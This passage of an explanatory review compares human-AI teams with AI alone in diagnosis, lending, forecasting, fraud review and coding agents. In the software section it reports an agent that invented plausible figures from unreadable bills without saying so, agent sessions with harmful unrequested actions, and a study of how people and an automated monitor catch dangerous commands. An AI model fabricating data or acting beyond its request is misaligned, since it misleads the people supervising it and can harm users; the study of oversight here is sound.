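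For some tasks, nobody can yet compare a human-AI team with full automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can't do the procedure without a doctor, so the relevant comparison is between doctors with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 685 patients in which AI software highlighted possible growths during the examination. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and in 40.4% without it. However, routine use may erode doctors' ability to find adenomas unaided.

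### Diagnosis with a language model

Diagnosing a patient from a history, an examination and test results is a much more open task than reading a screening scan, and the early results for teams were poor. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone, so physicians gained almost nothing from having access to the model.

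One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore wrote instructions that made GPT-4 follow a fixed procedure. The physician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis, after which the physician could discuss the case with it. Of the 70 physicians, some saw the AI's analysis first, while others gave their own answer first and could then revise it.

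| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians first, AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion, physicians second | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both procedures clearly beat physicians without AI. Neither was clearly different from AI alone, whose median score was about 90%. That score rests on 30 answers to six cases, so the trial could have missed a gap of a few points. The trial shows augmentation but no sign of complementarity.

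Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, and GPT-4 alone performed about equally well in both studies. They conclude that their better result came from the procedure rather than a better model. The procedure probably explains part of the improvement, but the physicians also differed. About a third of those in the earlier study had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

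The AI's diagnoses unexpectedly depended on whether it had seen the physician's first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first and 3% of the time when it hadn't. The researchers had told the model to ignore the physician's answers. A physician who shares her opinion before asking for a second one may get her own opinion back. In the Kong model's terms, asking in this order increases the overlap, and a physician who neglects overlap will take the agreement as confirmation.

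The second opinion still helped more often than it hurt. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer a physician would act on, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of that gain may come from physicians looking at the case again, because the baseline was their own first answers.

Lam and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians and AI models could improve each other's diagnoses, using 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident physicians, who are still in specialist training, made better diagnoses after seeing a ranked list from OpenAI's o1, the best of five models tested. The models ranked the correct diagnosis first more often when they received the pooled lists of several physicians. A single physician's list sometimes improved a model's diagnoses and sometimes worsened them, as one would expect of a model that tends to adopt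 the diagnoses it is given.

This is one of the more hopeful results for teams because the physicians improved on the AI's own answers. The AI made the final decision, which was true of few of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis. But several people's lists cover more possibilities than one person's, and several attempts by different models might cover as many. Pooling also saves no time, because several physicians have to work through every case.

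### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Training in AI doesn't seem to protect doctors from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. For one group, the researchers had put serious errors into the model's advice. That group scored 73.3% on average, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%.

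About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only those physicians, the loss among them was roughly 17 points. However, this compares wrong advice with right advice, which may have raised the other group's score. Without a group that had no AI, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the harm of wrong advice and how much from the lack of right advice. In Jabbour and colleagues' deferral experiment, which did measure clinicians without AI, clinicians chose the right treatment less often when they saw wrong predictions. Radiologists' accuracy also fell sharply in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment when the suggested grade was wrong.

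Doctors can also give good advice too little weight. In 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and two co-authors had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated each prediction as independent evidence, even though much of it came from features they had already seen. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues later found a similar result with fact-checkers.

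Doctors therefore need a way to tell right advice from wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the explanation can provide one. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

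| Form of advice | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the list usually agreed with its first entry even when that entry was wrong, perhaps because a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. Step-by-step reasoning gives radiologists specific claims to compare with the scan, which fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can check them.

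The experiment doesn't settle whether the step-by-step form itself helped radiologists, because GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this. But it disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three forms. On those cases, radiologists got 94.0% right with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. This smaller set can't rule out a benefit, because it leaves out many of the cases where the form of advice could have mattered. The 30% figure for wrong step-by-step advice also rests on only four cases.

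None of the forms produced complementarity. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. However, the cases came from a picture quiz in a medical journal, whereas radiologists ordinarily compare many images with a patient's earlier ones.

### Does a doctor's review make AI worse?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that if AI alone keeps outperforming doctors who use it, the usual safeguard of having a doctor check its work may be a mistake. They write that having people correct an AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They think AI already rivals or beats physicians at five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They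 expect AI to be ready to do some of this work without a doctor by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several studies in which AI outperformed physicians or standard care. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many as physicians did and ordered cheaper tests. In a trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

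Some of these comparisons overstate the AI's advantage. The physicians compared with Microsoft's system had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access, unlike in normal practice. The insulin result is more persuasive because it comes from real care, but adjusting one dose is a much narrower job than the five tasks. Two of the essay's four authors also have a commercial interest. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

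However, the evidence is dated, which works against the AI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that newer models have replaced GPT-4 and o3, and that many studies used models with no preparation for the medical task.

The claim that human review makes AI's results worse needs more support than evidence that AI outperforms humans. The 2024 meta-analysis provides some, since human-AI teams did much worse than AI alone when the AI was stronger than the human. The evidence in medicine is less clear. The essay cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies which found that physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone, but this doesn't show that they did worse. Nearly all of this evidence concerns doctors who have the last word on every case, so we can learn little from it about deferral systems, which send doctors only selected cases. Emanuel and colleagues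 themselves make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

Doctors in these studies may also have been unusually bad at working with AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many had never used advanced generative AI. Everett and colleagues' trial shows that a better procedure can close most of the gap between doctors using AI and AI alone, but it gives no reason to think that practice would make doctors using AI the better performers.

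### What do written cases leave out?

The main reply to the essay is that diagnosing a written case is only part of a doctor's job. Before anyone can test an AI on a case, a clinician has usually questioned the patient, decided which findings matter and left out the rest. Adam Rodman, a physician and co-author of Everett's, told JMIR, a journal of digital medicine, that he also learns from examining patients and hearing "the hesitation in their voices".

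This objection bears on complementarity. In Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment, teams clearly beat the AI only when people could see photographs that the AI couldn't. A written case is like the version without photographs, since the physician and the AI read the same text. Physicians add little in tests of this kind, but the tests exclude much of what they could add.

Missing information is a problem for AI too. A study described in Medical Economics tested 21 language models on 29 standardised cases. Given complete information, the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. They did much worse at the early stage, when the patient's complaint is vague and a doctor must decide what to consider and ask.

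AI has done well on real patient records, which are a harder test than tidy summaries. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested o1 on the records of 76 emergency patients. Using the information available when patients first arrived, o1 named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. Rodman accepts in JMIR that such results hold for real clinical data, but adds that they don't show whether using the AI improves care. The model also had only text, without scans or a patient to look at.

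The doctor's best claim to know something the AI doesn't is therefore what she learns from examining and talking to the patient. That is a reason to have her gather evidence, but not necessarily to let her decide. She could examine the patient, write down what she found and leave the diagnosis to the AI. Her judgement adds something only if part of what she noticed never reaches the record, or if she knows when the AI misreads it. Wachter disagrees with the essay in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), but concedes that AI will learn to turn a messy case into an accurate summary. His case for doctors rests on what else they bring, and on patients continuing to value it.

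A better diagnosis may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which a language model improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Ranji uses the trial to caution against replacing doctors. But it tested clinicians with AI support, so it is equally a reason not to assume that the combination must be better than clinicians alone.

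### Does responsibility make doctors more careful?

Some doctors defend their role on grounds other than accuracy. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, argues in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Parsons and Rodman think a clinician must answer for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because somebody has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome.

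That is a view about what patients are owed, so evidence about accuracy can't refute it. Whether making doctors responsible also makes them better at checking AI is a separate question. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their answers. The groups differed only in what the researchers told them about responsibility.

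| Who is responsible for the diagnosis | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
| The physician alone | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility shifts, with a reminder when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no measurable difference. Equal responsibility seemed to lower accuracy, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. It also left a much larger gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The shifting arrangement performed best. A general statement at the start is easy to forget, whereas this arrangement's reminder appeared only when there was a disagreement to settle, much like the adaptive cues in Okamura and Yamada's pothole experiment.

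The groups were small. The 22-point gap between the equal and shifting groups' final scores is also hard to explain, because physicians in both groups changed their answers about equally often, and more often than those in the other two groups. They may have changed their answers on different cases, but Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt, so the reason is a guess. They also don't report how many of the ten cases GPT-5.2 got right. The cases came from a medical licensing exam, the kind of question on which language models do best, so the AI alone may well have scored more than 71.7%.

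## What does the evidence from finance show?

Lenders eventually learn how good many of their decisions were, because borrowers either repay or default. Researchers can therefore compare people and software on real outcomes instead of written cases. However, nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Car loans

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a US company that finances cars, mostly for people with poor credit. From 2013, the company assigned each application at random either to a human underwriter, who decided whether to lend and on what terms, or to software that did the same job alone. About 2 million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans.

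The software's loans earned a profit of 29.1% on the amount invested, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. Its borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, even though it charged them 0.44 points more interest. Some of the profit is an estimate, because many borrowers were still repaying.

Underwriters sometimes had information the software lacked. Jansen and colleagues note that car dealers occasionally gave them extra information that helped a borrower get credit. But a dealer wants the sale to go through, so this information was probably one-sided. The underwriters also had reasons to be generous, since they earned commission and had to outbid other lenders for each loan.

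The company restricted loans to risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Jansen and colleagues show that underwriters approved an unusually large number of risky loans just below that limit, and that the software's profit advantage grew from 2.7 to 7.5 percentage points on loans in that range. Incentives may not explain everything, though, because people matched the software on simple, low-risk loans but fell behind on complex ones, perhaps because they couldn't weigh so many factors at once.

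### Trade credit

A second field experiment gave people more influence over a model's recommendations, and results improved. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with 428 firms that sold to other businesses on credit. The firms subscribed to a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. A random half of the firms got a slider for raising or lowering that limit and were told to use their own expertise and private information.

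The share of credit that became overdue fell 13% more among firms with the slider than among the others. The improvement came mainly from customers that were private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies or for private ones with such accounts. This suggests that the lenders contributed private information, one of the sources of complementarity. A supplier learns about its customers from their orders, visits and conversation. In one recorded comment, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start.

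The experiment doesn't show that the firms beat full automation, because firms without the slider could also depart from the recommendation, and actual lending differed from it by 62% on average. Costello and colleagues followed payments for only two months, and their main measure counted any late payment as a default, though paying late is much less serious than failing to repay a car loan. One of the researchers sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

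### Why do the two experiments disagree?

Jansen and colleagues compared people with software, while Costello and colleagues tested whether people could improve on a model's recommendation. People can do worse than a model on their own and still improve on its answers, as they did in Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment.

The suppliers and underwriters also had different knowledge, because suppliers dealt with the same customers repeatedly, whereas underwriters judged strangers through a dealer. Suppliers with nothing to add could leave the slider where it was, but underwriters had to set the terms of every loan themselves.

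The two experiments largely agree on the effect of competition. When customers had many suppliers offering them credit, the slider made payment worse. Costello and colleagues think lenders may have accepted more risk to win sales, much as the car underwriters did to win loans. A lender might do this deliberately, so a higher default rate isn't always a mistake.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing a team with AI alone. It studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit on the officer's terms with the profit they calculated the AI's terms would have made.

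On average, the officers' changes lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they raised it in 52% of cases. Officers did better when they recorded information such as a borrower's family support or the reasons behind a lawsuit. They did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower, when weekly targets were due on a Friday evening, and in the half hour before dinner. These are correlations, but they suggest that private information can help a team without making it better than the AI.

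The average may understate what the officers contributed. It covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any bad loans that the AI recommended and an officer refused. The company had also tried full automation but brought people back in 2023 because, under a cap on interest rates, the AI was rejecting too many applicants for the business to grow. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved, so total profit could be higher with officers even if profit per loan was lower.

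ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to critically evaluate the AI's advice.

### When conditions change

People may be more useful when the economy stops resembling the data a model was trained on. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares human and automated underwriting of US car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Some lenders automate many more decisions above a certain credit score, so Khoei compared borrowers just above and below those cutoffs.

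Before the pandemic, loans approved by software and loans approved by human underwriters performed about equally well. After it began, the software-approved loans defaulted more. The underwriters had started to approve smaller loans with shorter terms, while the software's decisions had changed little. Khoei argues that the underwriters knew payment relief was inflating credit scores and could anticipate layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest.

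This is reasonable evidence that people adapted faster, but lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans, which could have caused some defaults. Lenders that used both methods sent only modestly more applications to people, because they didn't have enough underwriters. A lender that wants people available for a crisis has to employ them in ordinary years, when they may add little.

### Forecasting share prices

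Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst that learned from company disclosures, industry trends and economic data. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), the researchers' own summary, reports that the AI beat 54.5% of human analysts' share-price forecasts from 2001 to 2018. The AI did best when it had a lot of clear information to process. People did better with companies that were in financial distress or depended on intangible assets, such as patents and brands. Maryland Smith (2024), the University of Maryland's business school, adds that people also did better in fast-changing markets.

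The researchers then gave the AI the analysts' forecasts as extra data. The combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and, according to the investment firm Alpha Architect, 54.8% of those the AI made alone. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's.

This is complementarity on real outcomes, though the margin is fairly small. It shows that analysts knew something useful that the AI's data lacked. But as in Steyvers and colleagues' picture experiment, a statistical model rather than a person did the combining. The AI also predates modern language models, which can interpret many more kinds of text.

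#### Evidence from language models

More information doesn't necessarily help an analyst who is short of time. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared analysts' reports that cited FactSet, a financial data service, with reports that didn't, before and after FactSet added an AI assistant in December 2023. The FactSet reports began to draw on 26% more sources and came out sooner after earnings announcements, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts'.

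The loss occurred mainly among analysts who had complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised several companies' forecasts on the same day. A machine-learning model that used the same information showed no such decline. Xue and colleagues conclude that the information was still good but busy analysts couldn't process it all. In terms of situation awareness, the assistant helped them perceive more without helping them understand it. The evidence for this explanation is indirect because the researchers could see which reports cited FactSet but not who used the assistant.

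Human advice can also make a language model's choices worse. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) tested a model that selected shares, with and without human analysts' recommendations. It measured results by the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return above a safe rate by how much that return varies. Adding the recommendations lowered the best portfolio's ratio from 0.61 to 0.37, compared with 0.27 for the market. But they improved every portfolio that used one method of weighting the shares. A quantitative method without the language model reached 1.01. The study is weak evidence that analysts help or hurt, because it compares the best of several portfolios over a single period.

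Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, are more positive about human involvement. They tested four AI systems and found that the systems' recommendations contained financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information. With suitable guidance and supervision, the systems could beat the market. However, some of what helped doesn't require a person to review every recommendation. For example, a developer could program the software to base its recommendations on official company filings.

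### Reviewing possible fraud

Fraud teams often use a form of deferral. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a large online retailer. A model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000 for its risk of fraud. The software approves purchases that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and rejects the 3% that score above 617. Analysts review those in between, plus some that other rules flag.

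An analyst sees the items, the addresses, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. This can provide evidence the model didn't have, but it takes much more time.

The researchers tested whether explanations of the model's score helped. Three professional analysts reviewed 500 real transactions in each of seven conditions. They saw the transaction details alone, the details with the score, or both with an explanation. Three common methods supplied genuine explanations, and two further conditions used random or irrelevant ones for comparison. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

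$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{\text{realised revenue}}{\text{possible revenue}}$$

This gives more weight to expensive purchases and treats approving a fraudulent purchase differently from blocking a genuine customer. Seeing the score made analysts faster, but explanations slowed them down. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations improved decisions.

An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), was more favourable to explanations, mainly because they saved time. But half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those analysts normally review, and it counted every mistake equally. Under those conditions, a tool that makes analysts more suspicious can look useful even if it would block too many genuine customers in practice.

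The newer experiment is more realistic, but three analysts are too few to represent the profession. The experiment doesn't show whether human review beats letting the software decide the uncertain cases too, because an analyst made the decision in every condition.

### Knight Capital

Fraud analysts can take time to review a purchase, but nobody can review each trade when software makes more than a thousand a second. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million because of an error in the software that sent its orders to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

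The software split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares. Knight had stopped using the software's Power Peg function in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, engineers moved the part that counted completed trades and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting once used to activate Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

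When the market opened on 1 August, the other seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when an order had been filled. Within 45 minutes, the software had made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Staff had received warnings before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the order software and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before trading began or used them afterwards to find the fault.

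Soon after the opening, senior staff noticed a huge position building in one account. But their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit or raise an alarm when trading passed it, and its figures were delayed. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The software kept trading while they searched for the cause. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused Power Peg to start on those servers as well.

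Staff lacked situation awareness at all three of Endsley's levels. They missed the emails, saw the growing position without understanding its cause, and didn't foresee what removing the code would do. As in other cases where people were slow to take over after a failure, they had to work out what the machine was doing while it was still causing damage.

The SEC found that a second check of the installation, or a procedure for monitoring the emails, could have prevented the loss. Knight also had no automatic limit to stop the software and no clear instructions for when staff should disconnect it. A person could have helped most before 9:30, when there was still time to read an email and investigate. Once trading began, an automatic limit would have been a much better safeguard than someone watching the screen more closely.

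## What does the evidence from software development show?

Knight Capital's loss began with a software change that nobody checked properly. Many developers are now responsible for checking changes written by AI. Early AI coding assistants suggested the next few lines, which the developer accepted or rejected while typing. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests the result, sometimes working for hours.

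*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per instruction.

Suppose a web shop sometimes applies a discount twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. She needs to know how the discount should work (the goal), which other parts of the shop use the discount calculation (the code's structure), which files the agent edited, and what it tested afterwards. If refunds also use that calculation, the agent's fix may have broken them.

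### Developers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude models.

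| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

On these figures, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but developers believed it took 48. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI probably slowed developers down even though they believed it had sped them up.

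The developers were fairly good at judging time in general, as their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They were also sceptical of individual AI suggestions, keeping fewer than 44% of them, and most reported making major changes to the AI's code. But they overrated the tool as a whole. A likely reason is that a developer does each task once, with AI or without it, and never finds out how long the other way would have taken. Some also said that AI made the work take less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed.

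The slowdown occurred among developers who knew their projects very well and were using early-2025 AI tools. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew better. Developers also said that the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge about the project. The researchers expected that more reliable AI could speed up the same developers.

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, so the experiment probably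 missed some of the largest gains.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants tried to make a program for training AI models run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. This measures progress between two models, not the benefit of AI over no AI, but it is another reason not to apply the 2025 slowdown to current tools.

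The miscalibration is likely to last longer, because even with a better tool, developers don't see how long the same work would have taken without it. A company that asks its staff how much time AI saves them is relying on the same kind of estimate that was wrong in 2025, and those estimates could now be too high or too low.

### What does the 68.7% figure measure?

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared 48 professionals with four AI agent set-ups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. People cite a statistic from the study as proof that teams of people and AI beat full automation by 68.7%.

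The 68.7% comes from a demonstration using a data analysis task that an agent called Manus had failed because it couldn't find the right files. After a person found them, Manus did the analysis correctly, and the team finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The figure therefore compares the team's speed with a person's, not with full automation. The researchers chose the task because the agent had failed it alone, so any success by the team would have beaten the agent. The demonstration shows that a small amount of human help can remove an obstacle, but not how often teams beat agents, and an agent that could find its own files wouldn't need this help.

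Across the whole study, agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. Some failures were hard to spot. When one agent couldn't read scanned bills, it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it, so a supervisor would have had to open the bills to notice.

Wang and colleagues also report that people worked 24.3% faster when they used AI for single steps and 17.7% slower when they handed it whole tasks and then had to check and debug the results. The people who handed over whole tasks may have been less skilled to begin with. The slowdown also seems to rest on only about three sessions, since about a quarter of the 48 human work sessions involved AI and three quarters of those used it for single steps.

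### How do people supervise coding agents?

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

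Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed strategy, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the pattern doesn't show that their trust is calibrated. To test that, researchers would need to know which turns contained mistakes and how many of those mistakes users missed. Interruptions could rise even if users were no more watchful, because users who approve everything in advance can't stop a mistake by refusing permission and have to interrupt instead. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with mistakes, as about a third supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

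Users pay more attention to some requests than to others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Approving nearly every command isn't necessarily careless, since most are harmless. Judging a command also often takes technical knowledge that the agent already has, whereas a plan concerns what the developer wants, which she knows better than the agent does. In the Kong model's terms, there is less overlap on plans, so her review can add more.

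Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. An automated check, in which an AI model judges each action, reviewed the same commands. This table is derived from the totals that Anthropic reports.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
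|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89.0%. If either could block a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is six more than the check caught alone, and someone would have had to read every request. People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

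The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them could explain part of that gap. But the gap in the experiment is so large that clicking "approve" on every command looks like a very poor safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default.

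Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than approving each step. In the study of 400,000 sessions, novices at a task achieved verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Software professionals did only slightly better than people in other occupations. An accountant who knows which rules a program must follow can catch its mistakes without being able to write it. However, a session that went well could have made the user look more expert, because an AI model rated each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user.

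### Does reviewing the finished code work?

As a second check, most software teams have another developer review a change before it becomes part of the project. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written changes. Almost all had passed the projects' automatic tests. The maintainers would have refused about half of those that passed, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. Some changes had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

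The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers also rejected 32% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know which changes came from AI. Review therefore catches problems that tests miss, but two careful reviewers can disagree about the same code. The study doesn't show how many faults the maintainers missed, since nobody had an independent list of the faults in each change. The agents also couldn't revise their work after criticism, whereas human developers normally can. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

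Review is also slow, and agents produce a lot of code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied about 700 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After companies adopted agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of pieces of work they finished didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often.

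A higher volume of changes could weaken review by leaving less time for each one. If a team has 50 hours a week to review 100 changes, it can spend 30 minutes on each. With 23% more changes and no more reviewers, it has about 24 minutes for each, unless some changes wait. Some increases are much larger. METR notes that Anthropic says its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Those hours are approximate because AI models estimated them.

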